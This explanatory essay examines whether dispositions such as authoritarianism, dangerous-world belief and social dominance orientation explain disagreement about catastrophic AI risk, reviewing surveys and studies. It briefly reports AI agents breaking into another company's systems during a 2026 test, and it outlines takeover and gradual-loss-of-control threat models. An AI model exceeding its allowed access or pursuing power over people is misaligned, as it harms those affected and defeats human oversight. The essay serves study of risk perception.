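# Psychological dispositions and disagreement about catastrophic AI risk

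## What researchers disagree about and what a disposition is

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. AI researchers disagree widely about how large this risk is, even when they know the same facts and work on the same systems. Some people attribute part of the disagreement to psychology. They argue that a person who sees the social world as dangerous, or who prefers some groups to rank above others, will weigh the arguments about AI differently from a person who does not. Testing this explanation requires an accurate description of the disagreement, and surveys of researchers have produced two very different ones.

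### Two surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Among other questions, it asks people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals how likely they think it is that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. The group published its newest results in September 2026, from answers it collected in December 2024. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had reported a median of 5% for the 2023 round.

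Individuals who speak in public give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

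A team at University College London found what looks almost like the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to 99,516 researchers who had written AI preprints in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. In the part that drew most attention, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" without offering a list of answers or asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the team's label for answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", accounted for 3.4%. Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

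Both sets of answers predate July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and found them divided, though the sample is too small to settle much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all.

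### Why the question format matters so much

A researcher can put 10% on extinction and still name misinformation as her greatest worry. Misinformation is already here, and she may have a fair idea of what to do about it. Portfolio reports this pattern among the AI Impacts respondents. Half of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, yet 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL question measures which concerns are foremost in a person's mind, so it can't show how probable that person thinks other risks are.

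The share of researchers worried about existential risk also depends on how answers were coded. The UCL team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and about human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could carry up to three codes. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could well have been coded as "malicious use". Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said which misuse they had in mind, and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Even on a generous count, most researchers named something else first. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", which is a stronger conclusion than their question supports.

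They argue that the AI Impacts surveys, by asking for a probability, treat respondents as forecasters with privileged knowledge, hide how uncertain they are, and leave them no way to frame the risk differently. Others had made similar criticisms of the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, explains that he declined to take part after reading the questions, because many were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, though the extinction question did not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how humanity was supposed to die out.

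Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, answers most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation does not mention risk. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people quit at the extinction questions. The most useful check is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of alarm.

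That does not rule out the possibility that worried people may be more likely to answer. Only about one in ten of those invited replied to the newest round. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calculated in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the 40% who gave a probability of 10% or more would represent only about 20% of the field. That would be a large correction, but it would still leave one researcher in five. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong selection can be. It put an adapted version of the same question to the audience of a Harvard event, whose median answer was in the 40% to 60% range.

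A harder problem is interpreting the numbers. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 for the year by which machines would be as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the answer was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same event, it was 2098. AI Impacts also mentions a 2023 experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the effect would hold elsewhere, but she accepts that expert forecasts are inconsistent and that nobody should rely on the exact figures.

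The level of worry in the field is uncertain, perhaps by a large factor. The spread of answers is more certain, because even among people who were asked the question in the same words, some gave numbers near zero while a quarter gave 25% or more. Part of that spread must be guesswork, and the same person might give a different answer a week later. The rest is disagreement, which psychological explanations are meant to account for.

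### The arguments behind the numbers

A single probability also leaves out the reasons for it. AI Impacts has compiled ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, with premises and counterarguments for each. The arguments overlap, and most fall into five families.

The takeover argument is the best known. According to this argument, people will build AI agents, which pursue goals on their own, but fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The agents will be highly competent, because developers build and select them for competence. Power is useful for almost any goal, so competent agents with goals unlike ours will gain power over humans, and their goals will then shape the future. A doubter can question any of these steps. It is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people, or whether competence beats every other kind of power. Corporations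 are also competent agents whose goals differ from the public's, so anyone who accepts the argument must explain why corporations have not taken over.

The second species argument reaches a similar conclusion by analogy. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. AI will in effect be another species with better abilities than ours, so it will dominate us. This version needs no detailed account of what AI systems want, which makes it easier to understand but also easier to doubt. More intelligent animals do not reliably dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants, for example, are far cleverer than beetles but do not dominate them. Human dominance may also owe more to accumulated culture than to individual intelligence.

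Another argument is that AI could increase the danger by making competition fiercer. Rivals under pressure can end up with an outcome that none of them wants, either because only ruthless behaviour survives or because the stakes push well-meaning parties into risky moves, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly accused his former employers of racing to build systems that they could neither fully control nor understand. But nobody has established the argument's premise that AI intensifies competition overall.

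The misuse argument is that people will use AI to cause a catastrophe. In one version, they use it to develop technologies that could threaten humanity, such as engineered viruses. AI speeds up the development of these technologies and puts them within more people's reach. The usual reply is that a weapon's existence does not make its use likely, and that weapons able to kill everyone may not be feasible soon. In the other version, people who get along tolerably now might, with vastly more power, choose futures that most others would find catastrophic. AI-enabled tyranny is one example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Ordinary authoritarian rule is not a permanent loss of control by humanity,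 however, so anyone making this argument has to explain why an AI-backed regime would never fall.

In the gradual loss of control scenario, AI systems become better than humans at making decisions, people sensibly hand more and more decisions over to them, and eventually humans are no longer in control. This could happen without a malicious actor or a seizure of power. In another version, events move too fast for human choices to matter. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on such risks, told the L.A. Times that "we are handing over more and more power to it". One counterargument is that people already use software that far outperforms them without losing control of it, and that they could make AI systems compete for their trust as companies do.

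The rest of the list consists of more general grounds for worry: that nobody understands how current systems work inside, that very large changes bring large risks, and that experts are concerned. (That last one rests on surveys like those above, and AI Impacts itself notes that most of these experts have no record of skill at forecasting.)

These families of argument rest on different beliefs. The takeover argument depends on claims about what goals machines will have, and the misuse argument on claims about what people will do, while gradual loss of control does not require bad intentions from anyone. Someone with a low opinion of human nature might therefore be receptive to the misuse argument but not to the takeover argument. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team tested this hypothesis.

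### How likely, how bad, and what to do

People also conflate how probable a harm is, how bad it would be and what anyone should do about it. Two researchers may agree on one of these judgements and differ on the others.

Disagreement about severity is the easiest to overlook. Two people might both put the chance of extinction at 1%, which in a world of eight billion means 80 million expected deaths. One might see this as a reason to drop everything else, while the other might distrust any calculation that multiplies a guess by an enormous number. Someone might also think extinction would be terrible but permanent loss of human control only regrettable, and the AI Impacts question combines both outcomes in one probability.

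The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, scoring probability, severity and overall concern separately. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study defined catastrophic as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one very bad hurricane can cause losses that large. This threshold makes the estimates less gloomy than they sound next to the AI Impacts figures. When the experts assumed the world would take pragmatic precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, so an estimate of probability includes a guess about what people will do.

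Researchers' views about risk do not determine their views about policy. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Yet 72% wanted more research on AI safety. In the UCL data, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the people who wanted this may not be the ones who named that worry. Even so, a study that finds that a trait correlates with support for regulation has not shown that the trait correlates with a high estimate of risk.

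### Dispositions, attitudes, beliefs and interests

A disposition is a fairly stable tendency to perceive, feel or judge in a certain way, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire or a task. People prone to anxiety, for example, tend to worry about many things, such as illness, money and flying, and those who score high this year will probably score high next year too. An attitude is narrower than a disposition. It is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as chatbots or nuclear power. A belief is a claim that a person takes to be true, correctly or not, such as that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2042.

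An interest is something a person stands to gain or lose. It depends more on the person's situation than on their character, so a researcher who leaves a company may lose the interest within a month but will keep the temperament. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of filmed interviews, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. In practice, interests and dispositions are hard to separate. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI. Their salaries might explain that, but so might the kind of person who joins a company, or something that company researchers know and university researchers do not.

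Dispositions are not sharply distinct from attitudes and beliefs. Right-wing authoritarianism combines submission to established authority, aggression on its behalf and attachment to convention. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy over equality between social groups. Psychologists measure both with statements about society, and many would call both attitudes. Dangerous-world belief is, as its name suggests, a belief that the social world is threatening and close to disorder. All three count as dispositions here because they are general and fairly stable, and because they bear on judgements about many subjects, unlike an opinion about one chatbot.

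Psychologists usually report the link between a disposition and a view as a correlation, written *r*, a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. The calculation is simple. Take each person's score on both measures and express it as a distance from the group's average, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). Multiply the two distances for each person, then average the products over everybody:

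*r* = average of (distance on measure A × distance on measure B)

Someone well above average on both measures, or well below average on both, adds a positive amount to the correlation, and someone high on one and low on the other adds a negative amount. At 1 or -1, the measures follow a perfect straight line, rising together at 1 and moving in opposite directions at -1. At 0, they have no straight-line relation. Most correlations in this field are far from 1 or -1, and a modest correlation leaves most of the difference between people unexplained.

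Because *r* is calculated from distances from the average, it doesn't measure the average. If the events of 2026 had added ten percentage points to every researcher's estimate, the correlation between anxiety and estimated risk would have stayed the same. It also doesn't show whether one causes the other. An anxious temperament might make someone estimate the risk as high, years of reading about extinction might make someone anxious, or a third factor such as age might affect both.

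Dispositions may affect how worried people are, which arguments they accept, both or neither. If a disposition affects only the level of worry, people who score high on it will give higher probabilities of catastrophe whichever argument they have in mind. If it affects only the choice of argument, two researchers with opposite scores might both answer 10%, one thinking of takeover and the other of tyranny. A survey that measured views on risk only by probability would then find no correlation with the disposition and miss its effect. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team reports a measure of personality, so the best-known figures on researchers cannot be used to tell which possibility is correct. Field's survey of 111 AI experts is somewhat more useful here, but most of the direct evidence on dispositions comes from the general public.

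## Authoritarianism and the belief that the world is dangerous

Authoritarianism could affect which arguments about AI a person accepts. People who score high on it tend to see society as dangerous, which should make them receptive to some warnings. They also tend to trust established authorities, which should reassure them when those authorities control the AI. Psychologists have tested parts of this among the general public, but hardly ever with questions about catastrophe.

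### What the scale measures

Scholars in Germany began studying authoritarianism in the 1930s, hoping to explain Hitler's appeal. After the war, psychologists measured it with a questionnaire called the F-scale, which critics thought was badly constructed. Most researchers have since switched to a scale that the Canadian psychologist Bob Altemeyer published in 1981. It measures what he called right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which has three components.

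Authoritarian submission is a readiness to trust and obey authorities that a person regards as legitimate. *Being mindful in the tax context in Italy* uses a ten-item version of the scale that includes the statement "What our country really needs is a strong determined leader who will crush evil". Authoritarian aggression is hostility that a person believes the authorities approve of, or that seems to protect the existing order. One item for it in the same version is "we have to crack down harder on deviant groups and troublemakers". Conventionalism is a strong attachment to traditional norms, and one of Altemeyer's items for it is that old-fashioned ways and values still show the best way to live.

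A single item can measure more than one component. The statement about a leader who crushes evil appeals to aggression as much as to submission, and its full wording also promises a return to "our true path", which brings in convention. Most researchers report only a total score, which *Differential Associations of Authoritarian Submission and Traditionalism with Fake-News Detection* criticises for hiding differences between the components. Many also use only part of the scale. In *A Shorter Version of the RWA Scale*, on the website The Authoritarians, Altemeyer complains that almost everyone "chops it up". A total score could hide opposing effects on views about AI. Submission might make someone relaxed about a government's AI, while aggression might make the same person alarmed about a criminal's.

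### Conservatism, left-wing authoritarianism and strongman rule

The "right-wing" in RWA refers to support for whatever authorities are already established. RWA does not measure party-political conservatism, as Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) point out in *AuAu*, a study of authoritarian answers from language models. A devoted member of the Soviet Communist Party could have scored high while wanting the state to own every factory, and a conservative who resents the police and wants the government to leave him alone could score low. RWA and conservatism tend to go together in Western countries, so studies of conservatism offer indirect evidence about RWA.

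Left-wing authoritarianism combines similar impulses with a wish to overturn the existing order. A left-wing authoritarian might want to silence opponents and punish the powerful on behalf of a revolutionary movement. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether many such people exist, and some now use scales designed to measure the tendency. People who score high on one such scale also tend to believe that the world is dangerous, so this belief isn't limited to the right.

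Support for authoritarian government is an opinion about how a country should be run. Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is a disposition that makes such opinions more likely. According to *The Dark Side of Ideology*, a large body of research links authoritarianism to a willingness to give up civil liberties and to restrict criticism of the government. But people high in RWA may still sincerely believe in elections, particularly where elections are the tradition. People can also support authoritarian government without being high in RWA. *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect* cites a 2011 survey of 34 countries in which 44% of people without a college degree endorsed "a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with congress or elections". Some of them may just have been tired of a deadlocked parliament.

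### From a dangerous world to authoritarian attitudes

The leading explanation of RWA is psychologist John Duckitt's dual-process model, which traces RWA and social dominance orientation (SDO, the preference for hierarchy between groups) to separate causes.

*An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* describes how personality leads to right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO) through beliefs about the social world. The path to RWA starts with a conforming personality, or low openness to experience in the five-trait model. Conforming people are more likely to believe that the social world is dangerous, a belief measured by items such as "Every day society becomes more lawless and bestial". This belief tends to make security and social control important to them, and high RWA expresses those goals. The path to SDO starts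 with tough-mindedness, or low agreeableness. Tough-minded people are more likely to see society as a competitive jungle, which makes them want power and superiority for their own group. Hamer and McFarland (2023) mention in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* that Duckitt also traced RWA to punitive parenting and SDO to unaffectionate parenting.

The evidence for both chains is fairly good, but weaker than the model's popularity suggests. When psychologists followed 165 people for five months, dangerous-world belief predicted later changes in RWA and competitive-world belief predicted later changes in SDO, as Duckitt expected. But RWA also predicted later changes in dangerous-world belief. Authoritarian attitudes may therefore make the world look more threatening, so a correlation between RWA and dangerous-world belief is weak evidence about which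 came first.

Evidence from several countries is mixed. *The Role of Threats in the Support of System-Justifying Beliefs* found that perceived threats, including these two worldviews, were associated with RWA, SDO and related attitudes in 112 of 186 tests across eight countries (60%). That is far more than chance would produce, but the link was not consistent. There is better evidence that the two worldviews are distinct. *Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic*, by Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues, found that in a representative panel of 1,600 Americans, dangerous-world belief rose during the first year of the pandemic while competitive-world belief did not.

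The link between competitive-world belief and SDO looks like the stronger of the two, but part of its strength may be an artefact of measurement. Perry (2013), in *On the Dual Process Model of Ideology and Prejudice*, concluded that the questionnaires for competitive-world belief and SDO contain overlapping items, which would make their scores correlate even if the belief and SDO were unrelated. Perry also found experimental support for an early step in the other chain. People low in openness paid more attention to information suggesting that others are dangerous, and were more influenced by it.

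A similar doubt applies to dangerous-world belief itself. Jeremy Clifton and Nicholas Kerry of the University of Pennsylvania used a new measure of general danger in nine samples totaling 5,461 people and found that the belief had a negligible link to conservatism, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Do conservatives believe in a dangerous world?* (2022). The belief that the world is hierarchical explained 20 times more of the variation in ideology, Penn Today's *Where political views and fundamental beliefs intersect* reports. Psychologists had reported for decades that conservatives see the world as more dangerous than liberals do. Clifton's dissertation (2020) had already proposed that they got this result because the older questionnaire listed dangers that conservatives fear, such as societal decline, and largely left out those that liberals fear, such as injustice.

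Clifton and Kerry studied conservatism, so they did not refute the link with RWA, but they made it less clear what that link consists of. Someone who agrees that society grows more lawless every day is already close to agreeing that the authorities should crack down on troublemakers. AI also doesn't fit easily on either list of dangers, since a person can expect to be mugged at any moment and have no opinion about machines with badly set goals.

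RWA also changes more easily than a personality trait should. *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* reports an experiment in which the threats of COVID-19 and terrorism could shift people's authoritarian submission within minutes. *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition* reviews research on such outside influences and treats authoritarianism as partly a response to circumstances. People still differ fairly reliably from one another in RWA, but a frightening AI incident just before a survey might raise both RWA scores and worry about AI.

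### What people high in RWA think of AI

The most relevant study of authoritarianism and AI in the public comes from Germany. In *'AI Takeover… doesn't sound that bad!'*, Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,027 people online and fitted a structural equation model, which estimates a set of links between variables at once. In this model, authoritarianism can affect someone's opinion of a particular use of AI through their attitudes to technology and to AI in general. The total effect is the sum of these routes.

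As the team had expected, authoritarianism was associated with both positive and negative attitudes towards technology. Its total effect on attitudes towards AI in autonomous vehicles was positive but small, and its total effect on attitudes towards robots was not statistically significant. Authoritarianism was strongly associated with more favourable attitudes towards surveillance.

Ambivalence can produce a result like the one for robots even when authoritarianism does affect what people think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra standard deviation of authoritarianism goes with 0.2 more positive attitudes to technology and also with 0.2 more negative ones. Suppose too that positive attitudes raise approval of robots by 0.5 per standard deviation and negative attitudes lower it by the same amount. Then:

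total effect = (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × −0.5) = 0

So a null total effect is compatible with two real effects that cancel out, as well as with no effect at all.

Asbrock and colleagues attribute the surveillance result to a general authoritarian preference for security and social order. *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies* suggests another explanation, which is that people accept surveillance out of obedience to the governments that usually introduce it. The two explanations predict different reactions to a private company that watches the public for its own purposes. People who care about order might still approve, but people who care about obedience would have no particular reason to.

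The German study is about vehicles, robots and surveillance, despite its title. Someone could welcome AI cameras in railway stations and still think AI might one day wipe out humanity.

In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) measured four attitudes to ChatGPT, including one closer to concern about catastrophic risk, the belief that it is a danger to humanity. Their main sample was 472 Serbian adults, mostly young and 72% women. They analysed men and women separately and reported standardised estimates, which give the expected difference in one measure, in standard deviations, when another differs by one standard deviation and the rest of the model stays fixed.

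The estimated link between RWA and seeing a danger to humanity was 0.13 among women. Among men it was 0.09 and not statistically significant, though the researchers did not test whether the sexes differed. The link among women is small but remains after controlling for general attitudes to AI. General dislike of AI was a much stronger predictor, at about 0.5 for both sexes. Among men, RWA was more strongly linked to the less catastrophic worry that ChatGPT damages people's ability to think (0.32).

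Knowing more about AI went with seeing less danger in ChatGPT among women low in RWA, but more danger among women high in RWA. The knowledge test had only four questions, and nobody has checked whether the pattern extends to experts such as AI researchers, who know far more than anyone in the sample.

These results are fragile. Jovančević and colleagues began with a model that contained every possible path, which fitted the data badly, and then removed the paths that were not significant. Estimates selected this way tend to shrink in new data, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. In a second Serbian sample of 117 people, no path from RWA remained in the model. In a German sample of 112, RWA was associated with negative attitudes to AI (0.25), which were associated with seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity (0.46). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.12. Germans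 high in RWA were also more likely to see ChatGPT as a useful learning tool (0.22), which fits the ambivalence that Asbrock and colleagues found. The paper's summary also contradicts the estimate for danger to humanity, because it describes RWA among women as linked to more positive views.

### What conservatism adds

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, measured conservatism with self-ratings, not the RWA scale. In the first of five studies, 400 users of an online work platform read a short introduction to AI. It included the worry that AI could become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to manipulate or hurt people, which is roughly the argument for AI takeover.

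Participants then rated how risky it would be to rely on AI. More socially conservative participants saw more risk in driverless cars (0.22) and in medical AI (0.14). For AI in general, the estimate was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Castelo and Ward suspect that a question about AI in general brings harmless uses to mind, such as music recommendations. This explanation is less convincing because the participants had just read that AI might turn on them.

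Later studies tested whether the gap between conservatives and liberals depends on the stakes. When 417 people said how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks, conservatism predicted slightly lower trust for consequential tasks such as diagnosing disease (−0.04), but not for trivial ones such as evaluating jokes. In another study, of 502 people, more conservative participants saw more risk in a driverless car (0.27) but not in music recommendations. If higher stakes always widened the gap, conservatives and liberals should differ most about extinction. Nobody has shown that they do, and the weak result for AI in general is slight evidence against it.

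Castelo and Ward attribute their findings to a heightened sensitivity to threat among conservatives, an idea that Clifton and Kerry's results call into question. A preference for familiar ways of doing things would also explain Castelo and Ward's findings. The effects are also modest. In the first study, conservatism by itself accounted for 5% or less of the variation in perceived risk and in comfort with AI.

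Conservatism is not a substitute for RWA either. More conservative participants were less comfortable with driverless cars, whereas people in Germany who were high in authoritarianism were slightly more favourable to them. These results may not conflict, since the countries and questionnaires differ, but it would be rash to predict one from the other.

### Predictions for each argument

If the dual-process model is roughly right, it predicts which of the main arguments for catastrophic risk each disposition should affect most. Dangerous-world belief is mostly a belief about bad people and social breakdown, so it should most affect how people respond to arguments in which malicious people cause the harm. Deference to authority should matter most where officials control the AI or tell the public that the risk is under control.

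| Argument | Effect of dangerous-world belief | Effect of deference to authority | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | More worry | Less worry if people trust the state to protect them | None on AI catastrophe |
| AI-enabled tyranny | More worry about hostile rulers | Less worry about trusted rulers | Approval of AI surveillance (Asbrock and colleagues) |
| Takeover by AI systems | Little effect | Depends on what officials say | Small, unstable link with "danger to humanity" (Jovančević and colleagues) |
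| Gradual loss of control | Little effect | Less worry if officials choose to delegate | None |
| Fiercer competition | More fear of rivals | More support for the country's own effort | None |

Only the prediction about officials' use of AI has much evidence to support it, and that evidence concerns approval of surveillance, not the chance that surveillance leads to permanent tyranny. Nobody has tested the other predictions directly. All the evidence comes from the general public. The nearest measure for researchers is the "traditionalism" score in a survey of people who work on AI alignment, which corresponds at best to conventionalism.

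Conventionalism may matter most for views on gradual loss of control. People attached to traditional ways might object when software takes over the work of judges, priests or teachers, even if the government approves. Their approval of AI cameras doesn't show that they would accept this, because a camera leaves the police officer in charge. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked Germans about AI at different levels of decision-making authority and found them sceptical overall. It remains unclear whether people high in RWA are more or less sceptical than others about handing over decisions.

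RWA might also affect how bad a catastrophe seems, separately from how likely it seems. Hamer and McFarland report that people high in RWA identify less with humanity as a whole, and that people who identify strongly with humanity care more about global problems such as pandemics, poverty and global warming. They don't list AI among these problems. If the pattern extends to AI, a person high in RWA might accept the same probability of extinction as other people but be less moved by the deaths of foreigners. This is speculative, since extinction would also kill that person's own family and compatriots.

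### A hard case: the trusted tyrant

According to the argument about AI-enabled tyranny, a government could use AI to watch everyone and to replace the soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order. It would then no longer need the public's cooperation, so nobody could remove it, perhaps ever. A person who scores near the top of the RWA scale tends to believe that the world is dangerous, which would seem to make the argument more convincing, but also to respect authority, which would seem to make it less so.

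Which one prevails probably depends on the government he imagines. If he pictures his own and regards it as legitimate, the steps of the argument no longer alarm him. Constant surveillance looks like protection from criminals. Evidence that officials already break the rules won't disturb him much either. *Attitudes Towards Rape and Their Determinants Among Men, Women and Non-Binary People* says that people high in RWA think authorities have a right to decide how far they may go, even to break rules they made for everyone else. He might agree that the outcome is likely, but he would not call it a catastrophe.

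If the government in the same argument were a foreign power that had conquered his country, or a movement that despised its traditions, a right-wing authoritarian could well be more alarmed than someone with a low score. He would feel no duty to obey such rulers, and they are exactly the kind of people he already fears. A left-wing authoritarian might instead be calm about the revolutionary government but horrified by the traditional one.

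A person low in RWA has less reason to distinguish between the two governments, since unremovable power is troubling whoever holds it. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same argument except for the government it names, which would be chosen at random, and asking separately how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. The gap between high and low scorers should reverse, or at least narrow, when the named government is a hated one instead of a trusted one. If a survey asked only about "a government", people would imagine different governments, and the correlation could be near zero even if RWA had a large effect on nearly everyone's answer.

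## Social dominance orientation and views of AI

In the dual-process model, social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for hierarchy between social groups, develops from the belief that life is a ruthless contest. Someone with this belief might expect capable machines to win the contest, but might also assume that machines belong at the bottom of the hierarchy and will stay there. Psychologists have compared SDO with people's views of animals, robots and ChatGPT, but they have barely studied views on catastrophe, and their samples come from the public rather than AI researchers.

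### What the scale measures

The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto introduced social dominance orientation (SDO) in the 1990s as part of a theory of why nearly all societies rank some groups above others. *We, Them, and It* (Weiß, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) quotes their definition of SDO as support for the domination of some groups over others "regardless of the manner in which these groups are defined". The groups may be races, sexes, religions, classes or groups made up by an experimenter. Sidanius and Pratto were thinking of human groups, so it is an open question whether the preference extends to machines.

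People completing the scale rate how much they agree with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply not the equals of other groups" and "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody". Other statements favour equality, and researchers reverse the scores on those before averaging the answers.

SDO has two parts, which Pratto describes in *Social dominance orientation* as support for dominance between groups and opposition to equality between them. SDO7, a 2015 version of the scale, measures each part separately, and the *French Validation of the Social Dominance Orientation Scale7 (SDO7)* (2026) labels them SDO-Dominance and SDO-Egalitarianism. A typical dominance statement is that some groups must be kept in their place, and a typical anti-equality statement is that society should not push for group equality. Someone who thinks that efforts to equalise groups do more harm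 than good might agree with the anti-equality statement and find the dominance statement repellent. Most of the studies that bear on AI use only a few items and report one total, so they can't distinguish this person from someone who supports group dominance.

People described as "high in SDO" are also usually less extreme than the label suggests. In one American sample of 283 people, the average was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.27. A person one standard deviation above the average would score about 3.5, which is still on the egalitarian side of the midpoint. Many "high scorers" in this research disagree with hierarchy, but less firmly than others do.

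### Personal ambition and authoritarianism

Because SDO is about groups, it differs from wanting power for oneself. An ambitious politician, for example, can want equality between ethnic groups. When Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues published the scale in 1994, they reported that scores were only weakly related to how dominant people were towards other individuals. A researcher's ambition to run an AI laboratory is therefore poor evidence about her SDO.

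SDO differs from RWA too, although people high in one are often high in the other. Dhont, Hodson and Leite explain in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* that SDO concerns dominance, while RWA concerns submission and convention. SDO mostly predicts prejudice against groups that have low status or compete with one's own, such as immigrants, and RWA predicts prejudice against groups that seem to threaten accepted norms, such as feminists.

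If people think of AI as something like a group, then those high in RWA should dislike a chatbot that undermines tradition. Those high in SDO could dislike AI because they see it as ranking below them or because they see it as competing with them. Only the second reason has much to do with fear, so a correlation between SDO and a general dislike of AI would not show whether the people who dislike it think it is dangerous.

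### Hierarchy and low concern about risk

The closest established finding about hierarchy and risk comes from research on hazards such as pollution and nuclear power. White men in the United States tend to rate these risks lower than white women and people of other races do, which researchers call the white male effect. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1994 that roughly 30% of white men, who rated the risks as very low, accounted for most of the difference. These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than other respondents. They also trusted institutions more and were less supportive of equality. The remaining white men gave ratings much like everyone else's.

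Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues later proposed an explanation based on their theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people judge risks in ways that protect the standing of their groups. A man who owes his status to industry has a reason to doubt that industry is dangerous, since admitting the danger would invite regulation and lower others' esteem for him. The team measured worldviews on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. In their survey of about 1,800 Americans, published in 2007, the unusually low concern of white men came mainly from those with hierarchical or individualist worldviews.

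The hierarchical worldview in Kahan's research overlaps with SDO, but his questionnaire covers American disputes over equal rights, wealth and the traditional family. It measures attachment to tradition as well as a preference for group dominance, so a result about hierarchical worldviews is only indirect evidence about SDO.

If the white male effect extends to AI, people who prefer hierarchy and owe their income or status to AI should give low estimates of catastrophic risk. In the studies that Jovančević and colleagues review, men have more favourable attitudes to AI than women, which hints at the effect, but a gap between men and women can have many causes. To show the effect, researchers would have to record people's race, gender and worldview, ask them how likely an AI catastrophe is, and find that most of the gap disappears when hierarchical white men are left out. No such survey of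 extinction estimates seems to exist.

The effect may also not extend so far, because people who expect human extinction cannot expect to be safe from it. The harm from a polluting factory falls mostly on people other than its owners, so the men who gave low ratings in 1994 may partly have been reporting, correctly, that they themselves were fairly safe. Kahan's explanation could still apply to extinction, because an AI executive has a status to protect whether or not he would survive, but the two explanations would no longer lead to the same prediction.

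### Humans above animals and machines

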